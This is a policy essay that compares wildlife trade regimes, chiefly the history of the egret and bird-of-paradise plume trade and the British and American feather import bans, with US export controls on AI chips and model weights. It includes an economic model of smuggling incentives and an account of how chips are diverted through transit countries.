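# Controlling a Diffuse Global Market: What Wildlife Trade Regimes Suggest for AI Chips and Models

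## How trade controls work on wildlife, AI chips and models

A trade control is a law that restricts which goods may cross a border, who may send them and who may receive them. Governments apply such laws to weapons, drugs and antiquities, among other goods, and the controls on wildlife are among the older ones. In 1900 the United States passed the Lacey Act, the first national law aimed at commercial wildlife trade ('t Sas-Rolfes, Challender and colleagues, *Illegal Wildlife Trade*, 2019). Since 1975 most governments have regulated international wildlife trade through a single treaty, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES).

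Artificial intelligence came under the same kind of law much later, in October 2022, when the US government began to restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. It used export controls, which are laws requiring government permission to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs them. It is still unclear whether anything similar could work on AI models, which are files rather than physical objects.

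The wildlife market is diffuse. Many people in many countries can supply it, many others buy from it, and no single company or government handles all the trade between them. AI chips come from far fewer suppliers, but the trade in them quickly becomes diffuse after the first sale.

### Chips, servers and model weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training or running a large AI model involves. Many AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first made for video games, and the industry still calls them GPUs. The best known are the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022), and the later H200 and B200, all from the Californian company Nvidia. To count different chips together, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

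Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, finds no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale. Companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo then build the chips into servers, the powerful computers that fill a data centre, often with eight chips in each.

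Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker, while others buy through distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe only a few major distributors but a scattered worldwide network of smaller resellers. The chips end up in a data centre, whose owner may use them or rent them out by the hour. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that every sale along the way is an opportunity for smuggling. He added that because the factories are outside the United States, American officers find it harder to detect a diverted chip or step in.

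Model weights are a different kind of good. They are the billions of numbers inside a model that training adjusts until its outputs become useful. Anyone with a file of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell only the answers, or release an open-weight model, which anyone may download. A rival without the file can still gain some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs.

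### The five parts of a control

These controls all start from a list. The CITES list covers about 41,000 species, according to *The world wildlife trade regulator is 50* by Challender and 't Sas-Rolfes. The treaty allows closely regulated trade in 96 per cent of them and bans commercial international trade in wild specimens of another 3 per cent, which are more threatened. The American chip rules list chips by capability, but they also list buyers. The Entity List names organisations, including Chinese universities with military ties, that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence, which BIS normally refuses.

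A permit, or for chips a licence, applies the list to a particular shipment. For most listed species, the exporting country's scientific authority must first make a non-detriment finding, a judgement that the shipment will not harm the survival of the species. This finding concerns the trade's effects where the goods come from, whereas a chip licence depends on how the chips will be used at their destination, and therefore on the buyer's promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes tracking every advanced AI chip, with each licence identifying the chips, their recipient and any planned transfers.

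Customs officers then check goods against their papers, which works only if they can identify the goods. Chips pose a further problem because one that enters Malaysia lawfully can leave a month later with different papers. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for policing chips over mobile networks, notes that American controls apply to the sale, with no verification of where the chip ends up. BIS does make some end-use checks, visiting sites abroad to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be.

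Penalties include confiscation, fines and prison. American officials also hold foreign resellers liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", though Avellar and Grunewald note that tracing chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical without help from the company's country. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's actions only if they knew of the plan, and BIS guidance bars them from deliberately avoiding that knowledge. CITES has no police. Each member country must pass and enforce its own laws, and the other members can suspend trade with a country that fails to comply.

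The fifth part is a control's effect on demand, whether planned or not. A ban can make a product shameful to own or push buyers towards a substitute. It can also draw attention to a product's rarity, and 't Sas-Rolfes and colleagues describe a "snob effect" in which some buyers want a species more once it becomes scarce. Chip buyers want computing capacity rather than rarity, and they do switch to substitutes. When H200s began to enter China lawfully in August 2026, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that they had come too late because Chinese-made chips had cornered the market. The Chinese government was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway, so it is hard to say how much of that shift the American controls caused.

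### Diversion and laundering

People usually get around trade controls in one of two ways. Both use the legal trade, which makes them less crude than hiding goods from customs officers.

Diversion means sending a lawfully sold good on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia (the transit countries) to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Those shipments are a small part of the alleged total, which Epoch AI, a research group, puts at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025.

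Laundering is the reverse of diversion: it gives illegal goods a false legal origin so that traders can sell them openly. Some legal orchid farms, for instance, take in plants dug from the wild and obtain CITES permits for them by claiming to have grown them. Unlike diversion, which needs only one lawful first sale, laundering needs a legal trade in the same product.

A diverted chip may never need laundering, because trading it may be legal at its destination. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported in 2025 that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China. Buyers there can be open about it. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, posted a record on its website of buying two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to Reuters' *Chinese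 university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). The Chinese government does set some limits, and in July 2026 it was planning to let leading AI companies buy only a restricted number of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

### The smuggler's choice

Why would anyone take the risk? The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer. A person commits an offence, Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. For a single smuggled shipment, counted in money, the expected gain is

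E = (1 − p) × R − p × (C + F)

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch the shipment, so 1 − p is the chance that it gets through. R is the profit if it gets through, which is the sale price less the cost of the goods, the transport and any bribes. C is what the smuggler paid for the goods lost in a seizure. F is the penalty, with prison time converted into the sum a person would pay to avoid it. E is the average result over many attempts, and it falls to zero when p equals R ÷ (R + C + F).

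In July 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, reported that racks of eight B200s were selling in China for roughly $420,000 to $490,000, a mark-up of 50 per cent over the standard price. At that mark-up, a rack bought for $300,000 would sell for $450,000. If seizure is the only punishment, and leaving aside transport and middlemen, smuggling is profitable on average as long as the authorities catch fewer than one rack in three. A fine of $300,000 for each rack caught would lower the break-even point to one in five.

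The formula also shows why the chance of capture tends to matter more than the size of the penalty. With that fine and a 10 per cent chance of capture, the expected gain is $75,000 a rack. Doubling the fine cuts the gain to $45,000, while doubling the chance of capture cuts it to zero, because the smuggler then loses the goods and the profit, and pays the fine, twice as often. If officers catch only one rack in a hundred, even a $3 million fine leaves an expected gain of more than $115,000.

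't Sas-Rolfes and colleagues likewise conclude from research on poaching that even heavy penalties may fail to deter without a high enough probability of early interception. Milner-Gulland and Leader-Williams studied the economics of illegal hunting in Zambia using figures from 1985, and found that the detection rate was probably the major influence on poaching. They also found that the type of penalty could matter a good deal, and that fairly small penalties would deter local hunters. Becker's model allows for this, because in it people who like risk respond more to the odds of conviction, while people who dislike it respond more to the punishment.

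A ban can raise both the risk and the return of smuggling. Before a ban, p and F are zero, and competition among lawful sellers keeps R low. The ban introduces the risk of punishment and drives out the lawful sellers. If buyers still want the goods, the price rises and the remaining sellers earn more. The net effect depends on how much enforcement adds to p and how easily buyers switch to something else. Challender and 't Sas-Rolfes warn that wildlife controls may signal scarcity, raise prices and so encourage people to collect and stockpile. However, some poaching research suggests that product prices influence illegal hunting less than the chance of capture does. Governments can also lower R directly. Missios (2004), in *Wildlife trade and endangered species protection*, models a government that can either spend on enforcement or increase the legal harvest, which lowers the return from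 poaching.

The formula leaves out a good deal about people. Some break the law without knowing it exists, and some are poor enough that a small expected gain beats anything else on offer, as Challender notes in *How can we effectively regulate international trade in wild species?*

### The three goods compared

| | Wildlife | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suppliers | Very many: hunters, collectors, farmers, landowners | A few designers, mostly American, and one dominant manufacturer | A few developers for the strongest models; anyone with the file for open-weight ones |
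| Ease of copying | Slow: some species breed on farms, others barely do | Very hard: it takes the most advanced factories | Trivial: it is a file |
| How long the good keeps its value | Decades for ivory; for a live animal, its lifetime at most | Several years, falling as newer chips appear | Months to a few years, until better models appear |
| Recognition at a border | Easy for a whole tusk, hard for powders, timber and look-alike species | Hard from outside the server; forgers can copy labels and serial numbers | Close to impossible: the file can travel over the internet |
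| Legal to possess at the destination? | Depends on the country and the product | Generally yes in China | Yes for open-weight models; generally no for stolen files |
| Countries supporting the control | 184 and the European Union | The United States and some allies; China, the main target, does not | No treaty exists |
| Harm to be prevented | Loss of a species or population | Spread of advanced AI capability to rivals | Spread of the capability to anyone with enough computers |

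Two rows of the table need explanation. First, chips hold their value longer than the pace of AI might suggest. Reuters found that Wuhan University of Technology paid 344,000 yuan in 2026 for four A100s, a six-year-old design, or about $12,000 each. Second, treaty membership is a weak measure of support. Challender and 't Sas-Rolfes report that illegal or unsustainable trade in listed species took place in at least 162 of the CITES countries between 2015 and 2021.

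The harms in the last row differ in kind. Wildlife controls protect a population from depletion. Because a healthy population replaces its losses, what matters is the rate of killing. 't Sas-Rolfes and colleagues accordingly set the goal as reducing illegal trade to sustainable levels, since ending it altogether is a remote prospect. AI controls try to keep a capability from spreading, and a leak does not reverse itself over time the way a population can recover. Smuggled chips accumulate at their destination and keep working for years, and a single leaked copy of a model's weights may be enough to defeat the controls.

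Higher prices also have different effects in the two cases. A higher price for rhino horn gives hunters more reason to kill rhinos, so a control that raises the price may be defeating itself. When smuggled chips cost more, buyers get less computing capacity for the same money, which is part of the control's purpose. Avellar and Grunewald therefore count a check as useful if it makes evasion more costly, even when a determined smuggler can still get past it. But if the price rises more than the smuggler's own costs, R rises too, and more people have a reason to try smuggling.

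## Feathers, 1860s to 1912: laws where the birds lived

In the 1860s women in Europe and North America began to wear dead birds on their hats. They wore robins and goldfinches first, then hummingbirds, birds of paradise and, above all, the plumes of egrets, which are white herons. On two walks through Manhattan in 1886, the ornithologist Frank Chapman looked at 700 women's hats and found birds or feathers on three-quarters of them, from 40 native species, according to Stanford University's *Plume Trade*. Milliners called egret plumes "aigrettes" or "ospreys", though the osprey is an unrelated fish-eating hawk.

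Egrets were easy targets because both sexes grow their long, fine back plumes for the breeding season, when they nest in crowded colonies and are reluctant to leave their young. Hunters could shoot all the adults in a colony at their nests, and the chicks then starved. Governments first passed laws where the birds lived, and only later banned feather imports.

### From the swamp to the hat shop

In 1887 the ornithologist W. E. D. Scott toured Florida's Gulf coast and met Frank Johnson, a professional plume hunter. Johnson was working for J. H. Batty, a New York dealer who employed men along the coast from Cedar Keys to Key West. Johnson told Scott he wished a law would protect the birds, at least while they bred, but since everybody else was shooting them, he might as well have his share. Scott's journal appears in *Feathers and Facts* (1911), a campaigning pamphlet by the Royal Society for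 the Protection of Birds. The pamphlet quotes the feather traders mainly to refute them, and also draws on customs officers, consuls and the trade's own sale catalogues.

In Venezuela, ranch hands shot egrets to fill quotas, and in Brazil, rubber collectors did it as a sideline. New Guinea had a more elaborate system. Walter Goodfellow, a bird collector who worked there from 1903, found about thirty professional hunters around a single bay, mostly Malays with shotguns. Each employed several local men and spent perhaps three months at a time in the forest. A steamer collected the skins every month. The trading houses kept the hunters in debt, so the hunters had to go out even when prices were low. The houses then stored the skins until the feathers came back into fashion.

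Most of these routes led to London's auction rooms. In one week of 1892, a single room sold 6,000 birds of paradise, 400,000 hummingbirds and 360,000 skins from India, according to *Murderous Millinery*, a history of the trade. Catalogues offered about 41,000 birds of paradise for sale in 1906 and about 28,000 in 1907, though traders objected that the same lot could appear several times.

Traders sold egret plumes by weight, which makes the birds harder to count. The ornithologist Herbert Job assumed four birds to the ounce and estimated that the 48,240 ounces of heron plumes sold in London in 1902 came from 192,960 birds. A 1911 estimate for small plumes was 870 birds to the kilogram, or about 25 to the ounce.

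A handful of firms ran the London trade, and they re-exported about 80 per cent of the imported feathers for manufacture abroad. Paris and New York were the other major centres. American millinery employed 83,000 people in 1900. Hunters could get $32 an ounce for egret plumes in 1903, which Job estimated was about twice the price of gold.

### Closed seasons, wardens and the Lacey Act

The earliest laws mostly set closed seasons, months in which nobody could shoot certain birds. Britain adopted one for wild birds in 1872, and India's Wild Birds Protection Act of 1887 let local governments ban the possession or sale of freshly killed birds during their breeding season. Twenty-eight American states had some form of bird protection by 1904.

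Egrets carry their valuable plumes while they are nesting, so a closed season in those months was the right rule for them, but also the one hunters had most reason to break. Argentina banned shooting from September to March, yet exporters shipped more than 6,000 kilograms of heron plumes during one breeding season. In New Guinea, the Dutch authorities closed the north and west coasts to hunting for six months a year each, but they chose the months when birds of paradise are out of plumage and worth little. Goodfellow thought this suited the traders very well.

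Guarded refuges were another approach. The Audubon societies, American bird protection groups, used their supporters' money to pay wardens to patrol nesting colonies. Job visited a large egret colony that he believed had survived only because its wardens were armed. But wardens could protect only the colonies they knew about, and Chapman complained that whenever he heard of a promising one, plume hunters had reached it first.

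The work was also dangerous. By 1909 two of the national Audubon association's wardens had died violently, including Guy Bradley, who was murdered in Florida. The association had spent thousands of dollars in the state, but it admitted that plume birds were scarcer than when Bradley started. It decided not to appoint more wardens there, especially on the west coast, until Florida set up a commission to enforce its own game laws.

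The Lacey Act, which President McKinley signed on 25 May 1900, made it a federal offence to carry wild animals or birds killed in breach of state law from one state to another. A hunter who shot a protected bird in Pennsylvania could no longer lawfully send it to a milliner in New York. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Nation Marks Lacey Act Centennial* (2000) describes two early successes. In 1901 prosecutors charged 48 men with illegally shipping more than 22,000 quail, grouse and ducks into Illinois, and officers in New York recovered more than 40,000 game birds from a cold store in Brooklyn.

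Both cases concerned game birds, however, and the Act did less to curb the plume trade. It had no effect in states without bird laws. It also did not cover birds from abroad, so more of the trade fell outside it as hunters exhausted Florida's birds and dealers turned to Venezuela. Congress did not extend the Act to wildlife taken in violation of foreign laws until the 1930s and 1940s.

### India's export ban

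The Government of India went further and in 1902 banned the export of wild bird skins and feathers, except ostrich feathers and genuine natural history specimens. The ban followed a survey of local governments and two decades of appeals like that of Surgeon-General Bidie, who warned the Madras government in 1881 that hunters were killing birds wholesale for their plumage. He asked for protection mainly for the sake of farmers, whose crops the birds kept free of insects. Traders petitioned for repeal in 1904 without success.

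This rule was easier to enforce than a closed season. A customs officer at Bombay or Madras did not need to know a skin's species or the month the bird had died, because almost any wild bird skin in a commercial shipment was illegal. Smugglers therefore hid the feathers altogether.

In 1908 the British Board of Customs told a House of Lords committee how smugglers disguised bird skins and plumes. Between 20 December 1907 and 15 February 1908, 23 cases of bird skins arrived from India described as cow hair or horsehair. In March another 6,400 skins came in beneath a layer of real horsehair. Egret plumes were sent by parcel post as "dress material", and some smugglers sent goods through the Straits Settlements, the British ports around Singapore, to avoid examination.

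Smugglers risked capture mainly at the port of departure, because Britain did not forbid the import or sale of the feathers. Dealers in London could auction them openly, and Indian birds appeared in quantity at the sales of February and April 1908. Protected birds from other colonies reached the London sales too. Australia strictly protected the lyrebird, but London catalogues listed 80 of its tails in August 1907 and another 100 that December.

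The Indian ban probably reduced the trade a good deal without stopping it. Sales of the Impeyan pheasant, a Himalayan bird, give a rough measure. One London saleroom sold 5,000 of them in that week of 1892, and a single auction in 1898 included 1,317. After the ban, the lots that the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds copied from catalogues between 1903 and 1908 ranged from 138 to 346. The trade seems to have fallen, but a few catalogues are not a full record, and hunters had already made the bird scarce in some districts.

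### Harmless origins for egret feathers

Bird protectors also appealed to buyers. From 1889, the Society for the Protection of Birds (the RSPB from 1904) told women how hunters obtained egret plumes and asked them to stop wearing the feathers. Sellers responded by changing their story about where the feathers came from.

In the 1890s shop assistants began to tell customers that genuine, expensive plumes were artificial "ospreys" made from quills, silk, wood or poultry feathers. The deception worked because few customers could tell the difference and many preferred not to know.

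Anyone with a specimen and some training could test the claim that plumes were artificial. Sir William Flower, director of the Natural History Museum in London, examined several "artificial" plumes and found them plainly real, apart from a few made from the feathers of the rhea, a large South American bird that was also in decline. In 1903 the Society bought plumes from about twenty shops in London's West End, all invoiced as artificial, and identified them as egret. When traders told a newspaper that more than a thousand people in London were making imitations, the Society asked for the address of one factory. The firm replied that the letter would receive attention, but sent nothing further. In 1908 a trade witness still defended the claim before the Lords committee, but could not produce an example.

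Sellers then conceded that the feathers were real but claimed that nobody had killed birds for them. They said these were "moulted plumes", which collectors picked up after the egrets had shed them. Earlier versions of this story had placed the collectors in China, India and Nigeria. In 1908 a Frenchman, Léon Laglaize, claimed in a letter that landowners in Venezuela banned shooting and hired local people to gather the feathers by canoe. He added that egrets lined their nests with their own plumes.

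Examining the feathers could not settle this question, so the Society asked people who knew the birds. Naturalists pointed out that herons build loose nests of sticks and do not line them with feathers. By the traders' own figures, Venezuela exported about 1,000 kilograms of plumes a year. Albert Pam, a merchant and traveller who knew the country, calculated that picking up that much would mean finding at least two and a half million separate feathers in swamp and jungle.

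The best field evidence is a 1912 letter from Edward McIlhenny, a Louisiana landowner, quoted in *Murderous Millinery*. At least 20,000 pairs of herons and egrets nested close to his house, about 2,500 of them snowy egrets, the species with the finest plumes. He had canoed through the colony almost every day of the breeding season for 17 years and had never seen more than half a dozen dropped plumes in a season. The few he picked up that year and the year before were often worn. McIlhenny had heard of South American landowners who protected their colonies to harvest feathers each year, but they got the feathers by shooting some of the birds.

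If collectors had merely been gathering plumes from the ground, the trade should have continued after British Guiana's government began enforcing a fine of $24 for each protected bird. But J. Quelch, a former curator of the colony's museum, reported that no trader had found gathering them worth his while, even near large and accessible bird colonies.

The story was partly true. A. H. Meyer, who had collected plumes in Venezuela for nine years, testified for the Audubon side in 1911 that no more than five of the 92 pounds he and his partners shipped one year had been picked up off the ground. Such "dead" feathers sold for about a fifth as much as feathers cut from a bird. Landowners in the Venezuelan district of Apure did want to keep hunters out, and in 1910 the authorities there banned the shooting of egrets. But the landowners had petitioned for help because hunters were wiping out their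 birds, and it is hard to see who would have enforced the ban when a messenger from Caracas needed 23 days to reach the district's only town.

The egret farm was the most attractive of these stories. In 1897 the New York Times described a farm near Tunis that kept 400 egrets, fed them minced horse and mule, and took their plumes twice a year. Philip Sclater of the Zoological Society of London tried to find it and failed. Another investigator traced the story to a German banker who had tried to breed herons in North Africa and lost his money. In 1899 the Washington Post reported plans for a 160-acre farm at Yuma, Arizona, but an ornithologist who enquired found only one pet egret at the railway hotel.

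Even some opponents of the trade believed the false claims about heron farming in Tunisia. Emil Goeldi, a museum director campaigning against the slaughter of birds on the lower Amazon, recommended that Brazil try the same method. False claims of captive breeding also caused problems for later wildlife controls.

### The ostrich, which really was farmed

The egret farm was plausible because South African farmers had already raised ostriches for their feathers. In 1864 a farmer named von Maltitz bought 17 young birds in Cape Colony for five shillings each and expected to earn £12 10s per bird from each of two pluckings a year. Arthur Douglas, another farmer, developed an incubator that hatched many eggs at once and left the hens free to lay more. By 1879 the colony was exporting 96,582 pounds of feathers a year.

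Ostriches are easier to farm than egrets. A fence will hold them because they cannot fly, and they eat almost anything, breed in paddocks and regrow their feathers in six to eight months. Egrets nest in trees over swamps, can fly away and rarely breed in captivity. Protectionists exempted ostrich feathers from their pledges, though some observers doubted that the plucking was painless. Many people at the time credited the farms with saving the species from hunters.

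Farms kept ostrich feathers plentiful for decades, but hunters went on killing egrets. This suggests that many buyers did not see ostrich feathers as a substitute for egret feathers.

### The traders' case

Charles Downham, a London feather merchant, defended the trade most fully in *The Feather Trade* (1911). He argued that settlement and farming were driving birds away, that people shot them for food and sport anyway, and that a ban would cost British jobs. The first point had some merit, and Alfred Newton, the Cambridge zoologist who had attacked the trade since 1876, agreed that clearing land reduced wildlife. Downham weakened his own claim about jobs when he told the Lords committee that there might not be much difference either way.

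Traders found it harder to explain why Florida had so few egrets. Downham maintained that the birds had migrated, while another trader told the committee that there had never been many. Gilbert Pearson, an American ornithologist, had seen several hundred pairs of herons nesting at one site there in 1888, but three years later he found a few broken nests.

The traders' most serious argument was that the supply of skins would fall if hunters were exterminating the birds. A London broker observed that bird of paradise skins had long fetched a tempting 20 to 50 shillings each, yet more were arriving than ever.

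That would be true if the same hunters kept working the same ground, but Goodfellow replied that they were moving. They had cleared the more accessible parts of New Guinea and were going further inland each year, and when they had depleted the area around Jobi Island, the steamers began calling at two new ports. Where he could follow a single place over time, exports fell. The Aru Islands had exported about 1,100 skins of the greater bird of paradise in a year around 1906. By 1910 one firm was buying the islands' entire output, and its buyer told Goodfellow that the last year's total was between 300 and 400.

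## Feathers, 1910 to the 1930s: import bans and a change of fashion

Plume hunters could move on to another swamp or island, so campaigners increasingly tried to close the markets where feathers were sold. William Dutcher, a leader of the Audubon societies, asked in 1910 how Americans could protect hummingbirds if hunters could kill them in South America and sell them in England. By 1922 the United States and Britain had banned most feather imports. A few years later the trade had nearly ended, but by then feathered hats had also gone out of fashion.

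### New York, then the whole country

The American feather trade was centred in New York, so Dutcher started there. A bill to keep egret feathers out of the state failed in 1909. The Feather Importers Association reportedly spent $4,200 fighting two bills against the sale of wild bird feathers, according to *Murderous Millinery*. In 1910 Dutcher persuaded the legislature to ban the commercial sale of wild birds' plumage, though the law did not apply in other states.

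The U.S. Congress (1913) went further in the Tariff Act of October 1913, which banned imports of egret plumes and of the feathers, wings, tails and skins of wild birds, whether raw or manufactured. The Act exempted ostrich feathers, the feathers of domestic fowls, and specimens for science or education. Customs officers rarely needed to identify the exact species, as with India's export ban of 1902.

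Smithsonian magazine's *How Two Women Ended the Deadly Feather Trade* credits a different 1913 law, the Weeks-McLean Act, which outlawed commercial hunting of migratory birds and their transport between states. But that law protected American birds, and many of the plumes on sale by then came from South America.

Neither law stopped the sales at once. *New Teeth in the Tariff Law*, a newspaper feature from the early 1920s, describes milliners openly selling banned plumes in almost unlimited quantities. Sailors on ships from the Mediterranean and South America smuggled many of them ashore under their stockings or in taffeta bags inside their trousers, so customs inspectors learned to look for men with thin necks and enormous waists. The feature attributes the open sales to low penalties and to the burden of proof, which required the government to show that a plume found in a shop had entered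 the country illegally.

Congress reversed that burden in the Tariff Act of 1922 by making possession evidence of illegal import. The 1930 version of the rule appears in the Senate Committee on Finance's *Importation of Wild-Bird Feathers* (1952). It required customs officers to seize a dealer's wild bird feathers unless the dealer could show that they had arrived before 3 October 1913 or came from birds lawfully in the United States. The rule exempted feathers that someone was wearing. The price of smuggled plumes fell sharply once the details of the 1922 law became known, apparently because dealers wanted to get rid of their stock.

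The exemptions caused trouble for longer. Importers could bring in wild feathers for making fishing flies if they signed an affidavit, and conservation groups complained that large quantities ended up on hats. Other importers swore that their feathers came from domestic birds of species that also lived in the wild. By 1952 the committee had concluded that the affidavit system had failed. It proposed replacing the system with a short list of permitted birds and annual quotas for a few others, such as 5,000 grey jungle fowl skins.

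### The British bills and the objection about Paris

Britain took longer, although London was the larger market. Lord Avebury, a naturalist and banker, introduced a bill in 1908 to ban the import of wild birds' plumage for sale. The bill exempted ostriches, eider ducks and birds used for food (The Spectator, 1908). It passed the House of Lords in July but did not become law.

According to Hansard (1908), the official record of Parliament's debates, Earl Beauchamp, speaking for the government, warned that a ban might send the trade to the Continent without saving any birds. Opponents of the ban would use this argument for the next thirteen years. Beauchamp thought it might work better to stop exports from the colonies. Avebury answered that many of the birds came from South America, Russia and China, where Britain could not control exports, but that it could end the profitable London sales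 that encouraged people to kill them.

The government itself took up the cause late in the parliamentary session, in August 1913, and tried again in 1914. Its bill would have banned importing, selling or possessing prohibited plumage, with fines of £5 for a first offence and £25 for later ones. Bartley Denniss, the member for Oldham, led the opposition in the debate of 9 March, recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914). "The Bill will not save the life of a single bird," he said. Buyers from Paris, Berlin and Vienna came to London for its auctions, and he argued that if the auctions closed, the same feathers would go straight to those cities. Another opponent said that an exporter in India did not care whether he labelled a package for London or Paris. Denniss added that the buyers would not visit two markets, so London would lose its lawful ostrich-feather auctions too.

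This objection was serious because hunters respond to total demand, wherever the buyers live. A British ban would have removed much of that demand if most of the imported feathers stayed in Britain, but if most were re-exported, dealers could have moved their auctions abroad and carried on. The figures conflicted. Charles Hobhouse, the minister in charge of the bill, said that foreign buyers took practically the whole trade abroad, which fits earlier estimates that London re-exported about 80 per cent. Yet the trade returns he quoted for 1913 showed £1,070,000 of imported "fancy" feathers (all except ostrich) and only £326,000 of exports, which suggests that most stayed.

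Hobhouse's claims about jobs were better supported. The feather workshops employed about 3,800 people, but only 600 to 700 of them worked on the fancy feathers that the bill would affect. Some 3,200 worked on ostrich feathers or artificial flowers. In May, one opponent still said the bill would harm 25,000 or 30,000 workers. France had more to lose, with about 50,000 people in its feather trade.

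Both sides also cited the American ban, which was then five months old. An opponent reported huge imports just before it took effect. This is an early case of anticipatory trade, the extra buying and selling between the announcement of a control and its start. A supporter replied that American feather sales had since fallen by a third and that shops had withdrawn some feathers. Another supporter asked why French milliners had petitioned members of Parliament to reject the bill if it was going to bring them business. The petition suggests that the milliners did not expect to gain from the ban, presumably because they would lose British customers.

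The obvious answer to the objection was an international agreement, as a British government committee had concluded after 1910. Ministers invited most of the world to a conference on banning both imports and exports. By May 1914 sixteen countries had accepted, including the United States, China and the Netherlands, according to Hansard (1914). The government had not invited France, the most important manufacturing country, which had already said that it would not attend. Venezuela, one of the main suppliers, refused because of its egret plume industry.

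The Commons had approved the bill's principle by 284 votes to 27, according to the United Press Association's *Protecting the Birds*, but the outbreak of war that summer stopped the bill. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, banned plumage imports in 1917. It relaxed the ban in September 1919, according to *The Plumage Bill*, a campaigner's letter to a newspaper. Another bill failed in 1920.

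### How the Act of 1921 chose the legal feathers

Parliament finally passed the Importation of Plumage (Prohibition) Act on 1 July 1921, and it took effect nine months later. The Act banned imports of all plumage except that of species listed in a schedule, which at first contained only African ostriches and eider ducks. It also exempted birds imported alive and birds ordinarily eaten in the United Kingdom (Irish Statute Book, *Importation of Plumage (Prohibition) Act, 1921*, 1921). The Board of Trade could license imports for museums, research or "any other special purpose", which came to include fishing flies.

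Passengers could bring in feathers on their own clothes. An earlier draft also allowed feathers in their baggage, but the government removed this allowance so that dealers could not import stock in suitcases. Even Denniss agreed, saying that any quantity of rare feathers could otherwise come in (Hansard, 1921).

Anyone who wanted to add a bird to the schedule had to apply to the Board of Trade. The Board then consulted an advisory committee of ten: an independent chairman, two ornithologists, three feather traders and four others. The Act set no test for the committee to apply, such as whether a species was in decline or whether hunters killed it during nesting.

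The committee was part of a deal with the bill's opponents. Sir Charles Yate, who supported the bill, worried that the traders would attend every meeting because their living depended on it, while one of the two ornithologists might well be away. He tried to add two more independent members, but the government and most of the bill's promoters refused to reopen the deal, according to Hansard (1921). Lord Buckmaster, who took the bill through the Lords, thought it was much weaker than the situation demanded.

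The schedule grew slowly. Hansard (1922) shows that the Board had added one bird, a South American rhea, by the time the ban began in April 1922. A later official handbook, *Customs regulations and procedure in Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, also lists the common jay.

### Seizures and sales after 1922

Unlike the 1914 bill, the Act did not ban the sale of illegally imported feathers, because dealers held large stocks they had bought lawfully and Parliament did not want to make those worthless overnight. Once smugglers had got feathers through the port, the Act did not stop anyone from selling them.

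Between 1923 and 1925 customs officers seized 161 consignments containing peacock feathers, 129 with egret, 59 with bird of paradise and 52 with heron, according to Hansard (1926). The consignments varied enormously in size. One shipment in the autumn of 1924 contained 136,000 skins of grebes, which are diving water birds. In 1925 officers found feathers worth £1,555 under the false bottom of a crate of Japanese screens.

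In 1928 Lord Danesfort proposed to ban sales too. He had a list of London drapers offering prohibited plumes, and one firm was advertising hats with egret feathers for 5½ to 12½ guineas (a guinea was £1.05). The government replied with a customs report that found no smuggling on any scale. According to the report, most seizures involved private individuals who did not know about the ban. Ministers suggested that the feathers in the shops were old stock, since well-kept plumage could last fifty years.

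Hansard (1928) does not settle the dispute, and the list of seizures gives some support to each side. It includes an albatross, a skylark, two lots of penguin and five of vulture, which look more like souvenirs than goods for the hat trade. But 136,000 grebe skins are too many to have been imported by mistake. Seizures also show only what officers found, and feathers are light and easy to hide.

Danesfort's bill would have made sellers show that they had imported the feathers before the Act, or that they had taken reasonable care to check. Ministers objected that English law did not make a trader prove his innocence. They let the bill through its second reading but would not support it further without better evidence of smuggling. The United States had accepted that kind of rule six years earlier, after its own import ban proved hard to enforce.

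Some of the trade could have moved to Paris, because the Continent was still open to British dealers. One peer advised those who feared prosecution to sell their stocks there at a loss. But the prediction that the trade would move was never fairly tested, because Paris set the fashions for London too, and by the time Britain closed its market, women in both cities were giving up feathered hats.

### Law or fashion?

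Campaigns to persuade women to give up feathers had been running since the 1880s. The Society for the Protection of Birds had 22,000 members by 1899, and it asked them to wear no feathers except those of ostriches and birds killed for food. It also advertised a London shop that sold suitable hats. In Boston in 1896, Harriet Hemenway and her cousin Minna Hall invited women from the social register to tea parties and persuaded about 900 to join a boycott. Other women kept wearing feathers. When the Society's branch in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England, wrote to local milliners in 1900, three agreed to help, and two of those blamed their customers entirely.

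These efforts had little visible effect on London's sales before the war. Herbert Job estimated about 193,000 egrets and other herons for 1902, and Avebury put the egret total for 1907 at 190,000. Dealers advertised 77,000 egret skins for June 1913 alone, according to Hansard (1921). These estimates are rough, but they don't show a collapse. The Bishop of Southwark told the Lords in 1908 that appeals to leaders of fashion had failed.

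Blaming women could also annoy supporters of bird protection. In 1920 a columnist in the *Nation* asked what anyone could expect when women cared so little about the birds. Virginia Woolf, who had vowed as a child never to wear egret feathers, replied that his article made her want to buy some. Her essay appears in Fashioning Feathers' *The Plumage Bill* (2010).

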